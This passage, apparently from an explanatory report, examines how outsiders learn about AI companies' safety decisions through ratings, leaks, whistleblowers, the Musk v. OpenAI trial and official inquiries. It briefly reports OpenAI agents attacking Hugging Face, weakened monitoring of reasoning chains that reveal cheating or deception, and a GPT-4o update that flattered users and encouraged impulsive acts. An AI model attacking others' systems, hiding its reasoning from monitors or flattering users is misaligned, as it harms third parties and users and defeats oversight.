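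SaferAI and the institute disagree more about governance. SaferAI scores xAI above both Google DeepMind and Meta, while the institute gives xAI an F. SaferAI credited xAI for written promises, including protection for whistleblowers and a possible survey of employees about future risks. Three of the institute's four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, including the company's actual record, and the fourth is about whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. None of the four covers who approves a model for release. SaferAI scores companies on describing how they make that decision, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 75% each, Google DeepMind 50% and xAI 10%.

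The two ratings also covered different versions of some policies. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and scored the policy's pledge to pause at 50%, the joint highest mark on that criterion. By the time the institute's reviewers graded the companies in June 2026, Anthropic had dropped the pledge, and the institute recommended that it restore it.

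## What have leaks and employees who spoke out revealed?

Raters depend mostly on what companies publish or choose to tell them, but employees know much more. They may have heard an objection in a meeting, watched a colleague drop a test to save time, or noticed that the sales team had promised a launch date before the safety review began.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on October 29. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, it shows who objected and why the executives went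 ahead, which system cards leave out.

### What keeps employees quiet

A confidentiality agreement prohibits employees from revealing the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement prohibits them from criticising the company, even if they rely only on public facts. Companies have good reasons to require confidentiality, but non-disparagement agreements mostly protect their reputation.

Employees also have a lot of money at stake. AI companies pay staff partly in equity (a share in the company's value), which employees may not be able to sell for years. Someone who speaks out may lose their job and their equity, and other AI companies may be reluctant to hire them.

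American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. Suppose an engineer thinks the safeguards on M, the imaginary model, are too weak, but the chief executive has accepted the remaining risk, as OpenAI's framework allows. The engineer may be right about the danger but have no lawbreaking to report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company or disclose that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had left in April without signing. He was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

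Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would not do so. He apologised for the clause that allowed it and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that had Altman's signature on them and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. The signature is good evidence that he approved the documents, but not that he read every clause. OpenAI dropped the threat to take back equity and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

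Until then, outsiders could easily have assumed that former employees were silent because they had no complaints.

In July 2024, a group of whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. Securities rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make them.

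Other companies used similar terms. Anthropic acknowledged the same month that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and it released former employees from those clauses.

### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their claim that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal activity and the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them.

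The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let employees discuss these risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Most controversially, they asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

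Companies have reason to resist that last request, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An engineer could misjudge a danger and give a valuable secret to a rival. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But without an exception like this, a company could ignore every internal complaint and use confidentiality agreements to keep the matter private.

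### New policies and a new law

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic later published its own whistleblowing policy. Anthropic also promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Outsiders can now learn from these policies who receives a complaint and what protection the company promises, but not how many complaints staff make or what happens to those complaints.

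California's SB 53 went further than these policies. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not forbid them by contract from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company that it has broken the act, or retaliate against them if they do. They are also protected if they report activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The activities need not be illegal, but the risk must meet the law's high threshold for "catastrophic".

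SB 53 also makes it easier to report smaller failures, because a large developer that skips a review required by its own framework may now be breaking the law.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

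SB 53's whistleblower protections have gaps. They probably wouldn't cover a salesperson who knew that executives had fixed M's launch date before the safety review, though another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. They also don't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper or an outside safety group.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

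Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that forbade them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, the clause came to light on October 21, 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned, posted the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. Other staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording.

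British law voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report of danger to health or safety. A court might therefore refuse to enforce much of the clause. But an employee who has to predict how a court would rule may well stay quiet. One employee suspected that Google intended the clause to intimidate people.

A Google executive told staff on October 30 that the company would not enforce the lifetime ban in its contracts against people who leave. Google also removed the ban from new employees' contracts but left existing ones unchanged. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reported that current staff wanted it removed from existing contracts too. They have a point, because a later executive could reverse the promise not to enforce it.

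In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner, a former Google DeepMind employee, describes how the company handled his proposal to limit military use of its AI. He wrote the 25-page proposal in 2026, including contract language and oversight mechanisms, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, then chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it first, and the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later, Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a Signal group.

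Turner knows what he sent and whether anyone answered, but he could not know what the senior staff discussed among themselves. They may have considered his proposal and rejected it.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set the rules for what Meta's chatbots could say. One rule allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Others allowed false medical information and arguments that demeaned people because of their race. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

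Outsiders very rarely get both a company's internal rule and the names of the departments that approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

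Meta's explanation doesn't make clear whether the reviewers who approved the rules accepted the passages or failed to notice them in a long document. Either would be a failure of internal governance, but the remedies would differ. The leak doesn't show which happened, because Reuters had the approved rules but not a record of the reviewers' discussion.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

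OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026, after an inquiry into a suspected leak about how its models reason. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or deception. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, that urged companies to preserve people's ability to check models' reasoning this way.

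A *Wall Street Journal* account, republished by Mint, describes what followed. In summer 2026, people at several AI companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni said he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

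Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt as OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation. The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said they named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous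 meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information.

The researchers said OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for firing them. Korbak said OpenAI cited contact with an outsider through unapproved channels. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Balesni said the reason was talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said hers was repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it thinks she did wrong.

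The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, made their case to OpenAI's board committee on safety, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being the source of the leak and said the article had undermined their work on limits that all companies would accept. They wrote that while Korbak was working on the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI was still developing its rules for it. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

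OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a note reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but gave no details. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. They supported embedded assessors and an industry-wide commitment to monitoring. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

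OpenAI had a real secret to protect and good reason to look for a leaker. It had also tolerated a lot of criticism. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. That is some evidence against the view that OpenAI fired him for criticising it.

But OpenAI has not publicly identified the policy or the information. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at the same time. This is some evidence of pretext, but a company that found three separate breaches during one inquiry might also act on them together. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly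 hoping for a third explanation, that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia".

The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because the deleted messages could have cleared the researchers or supported OpenAI's case. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice", and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone.

Outsiders still don't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or who at OpenAI decided on the dismissals. They could learn a lot from the written policy that applied in August, the authorisation Balesni describes, and how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal with outsiders. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. OpenAI had apparently not published a reply by the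 start of December.

SB 53 would probably not protect the researchers' conversations with Greenblatt, because he was neither a government official nor a colleague. Balesni's discussions with a senior executive and a board member might count as protected reports, but he would have to show that they revealed a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. His case doesn't establish what happened in 2026, but OpenAI had more than two years after it to write a clear rule about what staff may share with outside researchers.

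Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the matter, but the fear is plausible. Even if OpenAI had excellent reasons, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing the same. This may affect assessors too, although OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models from inside.

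### How to weigh a leak

A leaked document is usually better evidence than an employee's recollection, because its wording does not change with time. But it may be a draft or a version the company has since replaced. An employee may also remember what the document leaves out, such as the tone of a meeting or the reason a manager gave for hurrying.

It also matters whether the source saw the event or heard about it. The warning about monitoring at OpenAI passed from employees to a newspaper and then to members of Congress. The lawmakers' letter drew more attention to the claim but contained no new firsthand account.

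A source's motive is a reason to corroborate a claim rather than dismiss it. Employees who have lost their jobs may want revenge, and those who own valuable shares have reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his wealth by refusing to sign, so it is hard to argue that he spoke out for money.

Corroboration is strongest when the witnesses are independent. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said that staff had complained about OpenAI's security to its leaders and board since before late 2022. Their accounts would be strong evidence if each of them had made such a complaint, but little better than one account if they had all heard about the same complaint. Aschenbrenner has also said that he took security concerns to the board, which fits the report, but readers cannot tell whether he was one of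 the five.

A company can respond to a report without denying its claims, so it helps to check which claims the company denied. OpenAI responded to the security story by saying that it invests heavily in protection and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. It did not deny that the employees had complained or that managers had put speed first.

A specific denial deserves more weight, but it can be wrong. Sherwood News reported in 2024 that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, but later changed its account and told *The New York Times* that it had run small tests with an early version of the model before the joint safety board reviewed them. Reporters could check the claim and the denial because both were specific.

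Some employees' claims are too general for any single document to prove or disprove. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", the NZ Herald reported. He was well placed to judge because he had co-led one of the company's safety teams.

The table applies these tests to the main cases.

| Claim | Evidence | Company's answer | What an outsider can conclude |
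|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules allowed romantic chats with children | An internal document | Confirmed it was genuine; called the passages errors | The rule existed, and named departments approved the document |
| OpenAI could cancel former employees' equity | Signed company documents | Apologised and dropped the terms; Altman said he had not known | The terms existed; how much Altman knew is uncertain |
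| Google DeepMind's senior policy staff did not answer a proposal on military use | Turner's first-hand account | Google says it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles | Probably true; their reasons are unknown |
| OpenAI executives put speed ahead of monitoring | Employees' warnings, reported by a newspaper | Did not mention the warnings in an August letter, according to the lawmakers | Plausible, but messages or further witnesses would help |
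| OpenAI fired three researchers for their safety work | Their first-hand accounts of events; an inference about motive | Denied it, and alleged a breach of trust without details | The dismissals happened; the reason remains open |

### What silence shows

Most safety decisions never leak, so an absence of leaks doesn't show that nothing went wrong. As an illustration, suppose that a company skipped five safety reviews, and that each had an independent 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that all five would stay secret is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%.

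Silence is still weak evidence that a company behaved well. If 100 companies each skipped five reviews and another 100 skipped none, outsiders would hear nothing about the second 100 or about roughly 59 of the first. Hearing nothing about a company would therefore lower the probability that it skipped the reviews from 50% to about 37% (59 out of 159).

The chances are probably not independent, because the same few employees may know about all five reviews and have signed the same agreements. Suppose each skipped review has a 20% chance of becoming public at half of the careless companies and no chance at the other half. The average chance is still 10%, but the probability that all five stay secret rises to about 66%.

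Fear has a similar effect, making silence less reassuring even when the company frightens its employees by accident. If a few unexplained dismissals cut the chance that each skipped review is exposed from 10% to 5%, the probability that none is exposed rises to about 77%. An outsider who hears nothing should then put the probability that the company skipped the reviews at about 44%, instead of 37%.

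## What have court testimony and official inquiries established?

Employees who speak out choose what to reveal, and their employer can decline to respond, but a court can require both to answer. The most detailed sworn evidence about safety decisions at an AI company probably comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and later started a competitor, xAI. He claimed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich themselves.

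### How a lawsuit brings out internal records

In an American civil case, much of the evidence comes out before the trial, during discovery. Each side can demand documents, emails and text messages relevant to the claims, including embarrassing ones. A company can withhold privileged legal advice and ask the judge to limit access to trade secrets. OpenAI feared that Musk was suing partly to learn about its technology, and Fortune (2024) reported that the company asked the court to supervise his demands with particular care.

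Lawyers also take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before the trial, normally for up to seven hours. At the trial, each side cross-examines the other's witnesses, often using the witness's own messages. This can bring out facts that didn't come up under friendlier questioning.

Most of what the parties exchange never becomes public. Outsiders normally see a document only if one side files it with the court or shows it at trial, and the judge can still seal it. In the months before this trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman and other leading figures (The Verge, 2026).

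The parties file the passages that help them. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of picking snippets from Brockman's private journal. Musk's filing quoted the journal to show that he had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic". OpenAI published a longer extract in which Musk talked about turning the nonprofit into a company. The longer extract is more informative, but it was also selected by a party to the case.

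Some evidence comes out by accident. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* that Musk's lawyers failed to object to one document, which made it possible to introduce evidence about his $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI.

The legal question also limits what a trial can establish. Musk's two claims, "breach of charitable trust" and "unjust enrichment", did not require the jury to decide whether OpenAI's safety process worked. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk, but neither side is unscathed* (2026). Safety mattered mainly as evidence that OpenAI had neglected its mission and that Altman was unreliable. Neither side had much reason to take the jury through an ordinary safety review from start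 to finish.

### What outsiders knew before the trial

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). The board gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

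The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary of the findings but no full report. According to the summary, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and the board had acted within its discretion, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI also said the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. Outsiders could not check this because they could not see what the witnesses had told the firm.

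In May 2024, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. In March 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* published an extract from Keach Hagey's book about Altman, with specific examples. A month later, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's case. One of them, Todor Markov, attached a declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees, as Fortune (2025) reported. A declaration is a sworn written statement, but nobody cross-examines the person who writes it. Markov had also moved to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

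### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed new models for serious risks before release. An email exhibit described by The Verge (2026) shows that Altman proposed a similar check in October 2015, before OpenAI was founded. He suggested a "Safety Board" that would serve as a "second key" for releases, with himself and Musk as the first members. A second key implies the power to veto a release, which OpenAI's current advisory group does not have.

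McCauley testified that Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board reviewed it, according to what appears to be a Business Insider article reposted on the website Sarkari Forms. The core of her claim is documented. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had run tests in India in 2022 and eventually admitted that they came before the board's review. The trial added sworn testimony from a former director, more than three years after the tests. Her account does not establish whether Microsoft or OpenAI should have stopped them.

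Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. The jury watched the deposition on May 6. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk* (Ratnam, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's.

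Murati knew first-hand what each man had told her, but she had to infer that Altman's statement was false. Her "no" does not establish that he knew it was false, since he might have misunderstood a lawyer or spoken to a different one. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) states that Altman lied, which goes further than the question and answer it quotes. But an honest mistake would also be worrying, because a chief executive should know whether a model needs a safety review.

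Hagey had published much the same story in 2025. She reported that the directors had received screenshots of Murati's Slack messages, including one in which Altman made the claim about the legal department. If that is right, a written record of his claim exists, and the main uncertainty is what the lawyers had told him.

Murati's answer also does not show that the model was released without a review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it was, and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra, reporting on that day in court, noted that Schizer's job was to give an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove. So his answer is not evidence that Altman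 released the model without a review.

### What the directors and a safety researcher said

McCauley said the board was concerned about Altman's resistance to oversight and his dishonesty, and had heard complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified. Her reasons matter to outsiders because the old board, like the present one, depended on executives for information. She also relayed second-hand reports that Altman and Brockman had phoned employees after the removal and called it an "evil coup".

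Toner's deposition dealt more directly with the quality of the safety work, on which she gave an informed opinion. She compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, meaning that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Lopatto (2026), who reported live from the courtroom, wrote that Toner described the Deployment Safety Board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

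Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reason to help his case. But Toner, who had no such tie, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

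Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team, which considered the risks of artificial general intelligence. She said the company became less focused on research and more on products. She also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved her team and the Superalignment Team, which had worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. OpenAI offered their members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. Outsiders already knew that OpenAI had dissolved both teams. Campbell thought it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission without them, but that is a matter of opinion.

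Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that developing commercial AI products takes a great deal of computing power, which OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She did not accept that the mission necessarily required it. Altman's position was that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. If he was right, some of the change Campbell described was necessary to pursue the mission.

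Murati conceded that, despite her criticisms of Altman, she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart. She described her criticism of him as "completely management related", which fits the WilmerHale summary's claim that the removal was not about product safety.

However, the distinction between management and safety can mislead. One of the alleged false statements was about whether a model needed a safety review. The directors may have removed Altman for dishonesty without thinking that any particular model was dangerous, but they could not oversee safety through a chief executive they did not believe. Readers of the summary would not have learned that the distrust extended to the safety process. WilmerHale may well have investigated the claim and found an innocent explanation,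 but OpenAI published nothing to show this.

### How independent the witnesses were

Several former insiders testified that Altman was dishonest, but some of them relied on the same source. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" at the start of a 52-page memo he wrote for the independent directors in 2023. In his October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He had believed her information without checking it with others, and he said he had come to see the importance of first-hand knowledge.

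Toner confirmed that the directors' conversations with Murati were a significant factor in their decision, and complained that Murati had been unwilling to tell her own team so. In testimony quoted by The Verge (2026), Toner said Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind".

On the disputed legal exemption, then, the accounts of Murati, Sutskever and the directors are closer to one source than to four independent ones. They had separate evidence on other matters. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and the directors knew firsthand what Altman had and had not told them in meetings.

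Reports of testimony also contain mistakes. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives. Khaleej Times reported that she was describing Altman, which fits the rest of her evidence much better. It is worth checking the transcript before relying on a single phrase.

### Altman's answers and the verdict

Ruwitch (2026) reports on Altman's May 12 testimony in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. When Molo asked whether he was trustworthy, Altman said, "I believe so." He admitted that he had not told the truth at times in his life, and said he had heard that business associates called him a liar. These exchanges were about his honesty in general, so they don't help an outsider determine what the lawyers had told him about GPT-4 Turbo.

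OpenAI responded mainly by attacking Musk, who brought the case. Its lawyers argued that he had supported a for-profit company as long as he could control it, and was now trying to damage a competitor. Musk presented himself as the defender of safety, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that he had not made xAI a nonprofit. An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety. These points bear on Musk's motives, but not on whether Microsoft's tests in India went ahead without a review.

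On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal. Because the missed deadline settled the case, neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Altman had misled anyone or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The verdict also did not clear OpenAI's safety process or discredit the witnesses who criticised it.

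The table shows how far the trial advanced public knowledge on each point.

| Point | Earlier public account | What the trial added in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old board did not trust Altman | The board's statement, November 2023 | Reasons, from three of the four directors who removed him | Documented that they distrusted him; disputed whether they were right to |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in India before the safety board's review | *The New York Times* and Microsoft's admission, 2024 | McCauley's testimony | Early tests documented; further details sworn |
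| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had exempted a model | Hagey, March 2025 | Murati's answer under oath | Sworn but disputed, since Altman maintains that he is honest |
| GPT-4 Turbo went out without a safety review | Hagey reported the alleged exemption | Molo's contention | Not established |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without consulting the board | Toner, May 2024 | Zilis's testimony | Sworn, by a witness with ties to Musk |
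| OpenAI dissolved two safety teams | Announcements and resignations, 2024 | Campbell's account of why she left | Documented; the effect on the mission is opinion |
| The safety board's methods were "slapdash" | None as direct | Toner's deposition | Opinion |

The press had already reported most of the specific claims. The trial mainly added testimony from named witnesses under oath, about two and a half years after the board crisis. It revealed much less about how the Deployment Safety Board worked, such as what tests it asked for or whether it ever rejected a model. One exhibit, a text in which Murati told Altman "Sam this is very bad" during his brief removal, became a popular joke online, according to Fortune (2026).

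The evidence may still be useful in other cases. Three days after the verdict, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give its opponents in a group of copyright suits depositions from the Musk case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). Those suits are unlikely to reveal much about safety reviews, but a witness who gives a different account in a later case will have to explain the change.

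### Inquiries by parliaments and regulators

Musk's lawyers asked about safety because it helped their case. Legislators and regulators can investigate safety itself, even if they have suffered no loss.

In October 2026, a parliamentary hearing in Sydney examined OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Committees of Australia's federal parliament can generally summon witnesses and demand documents, and either house can treat a refusal as contempt. The law allows up to six months in prison for a person and a fine of up to A$25,000 for a company, which is a trivial amount for OpenAI. These powers are also hard to use against executives who live in California, so a committee depends heavily on what the company is willing to send.

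Parliamentary privilege protects Australian witnesses, because a court generally can't use their evidence to establish liability or attack their credibility. That should make a company more willing to be frank, but it also means a plaintiff could not use the answers as Musk's lawyers used Murati's deposition. Public hearings produce an official transcript, which records members' questions and witnesses' answers but is not a finding that the answers were true.

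Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened a probe of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. A senator acting alone can only request information. A Senate committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena, and if a company refuses to comply, the Senate can ask a court to enforce it or refer the matter for prosecution. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October had less power because their party was in the minority and could not issue a subpoena without Republican votes.

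A legislative committee can learn a great deal about a company's internal safety process. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a House committee spent 18 months investigating and collected an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the aviation regulator and others. Its 2020 report quoted employees' messages and traced how safety decisions were made inside the company. No legislature appears to have published anything comparable about an AI developer. The deaths made the Boeing inquiry urgent, and the party that controlled the committee supported it. An inquiry into an AI company may not have the same urgency or political support.

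The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has stronger powers than a single senator but publishes less. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

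The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which require a company to produce documents, answer written questions and send people to testify. If the company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC generally has to keep the material confidential while it investigates, and it may close a case without explaining its findings. It usually investigates whether a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, which may be narrower than what outsiders want to know. A company that accurately described a reckless process might have a fairly good defence against a deception charge.

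An earlier inquiry shows how little may become public. In July 2023, *The Washington Post* published a leaked 20-page FTC demand to OpenAI, which included questions about how the company assessed a model's risks before release. OpenAI's answers would be very useful for understanding the period before Altman's removal. More than three years later, the FTC appears not to have published them.

The FTC can also order companies to provide information for a general study. It sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others in January 2024, and published a staff report a year later. That report was about investments and partnerships, but the agency could use the same power to study how developers approve models. It would probably have to leave out trade secrets, though it could still describe common practices and weaknesses without naming the companies.

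The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's plan to restructure because they oversee charities connected with their states. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general published her conditions for not objecting. One was that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Preparedness Framework had not expressly given the committee that power. Outsiders thus learned of an important rule, and OpenAI made a commitment to a public authority that could hold the company to it. But outsiders did not get the internal records that the attorney general's staff had examined, and they still have no regular way to learn whether the committee has used its power.

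## What do investigations of incidents reveal about a company's process?

When outsiders notice a failure, the company often has to explain decisions it would otherwise have kept private. To build a timeline, investigators have to establish when the first warning came, who received it and what that person did next. They may also find out whether the company's written safeguards worked in practice. Two of the fullest accounts of this kind concern OpenAI.

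### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

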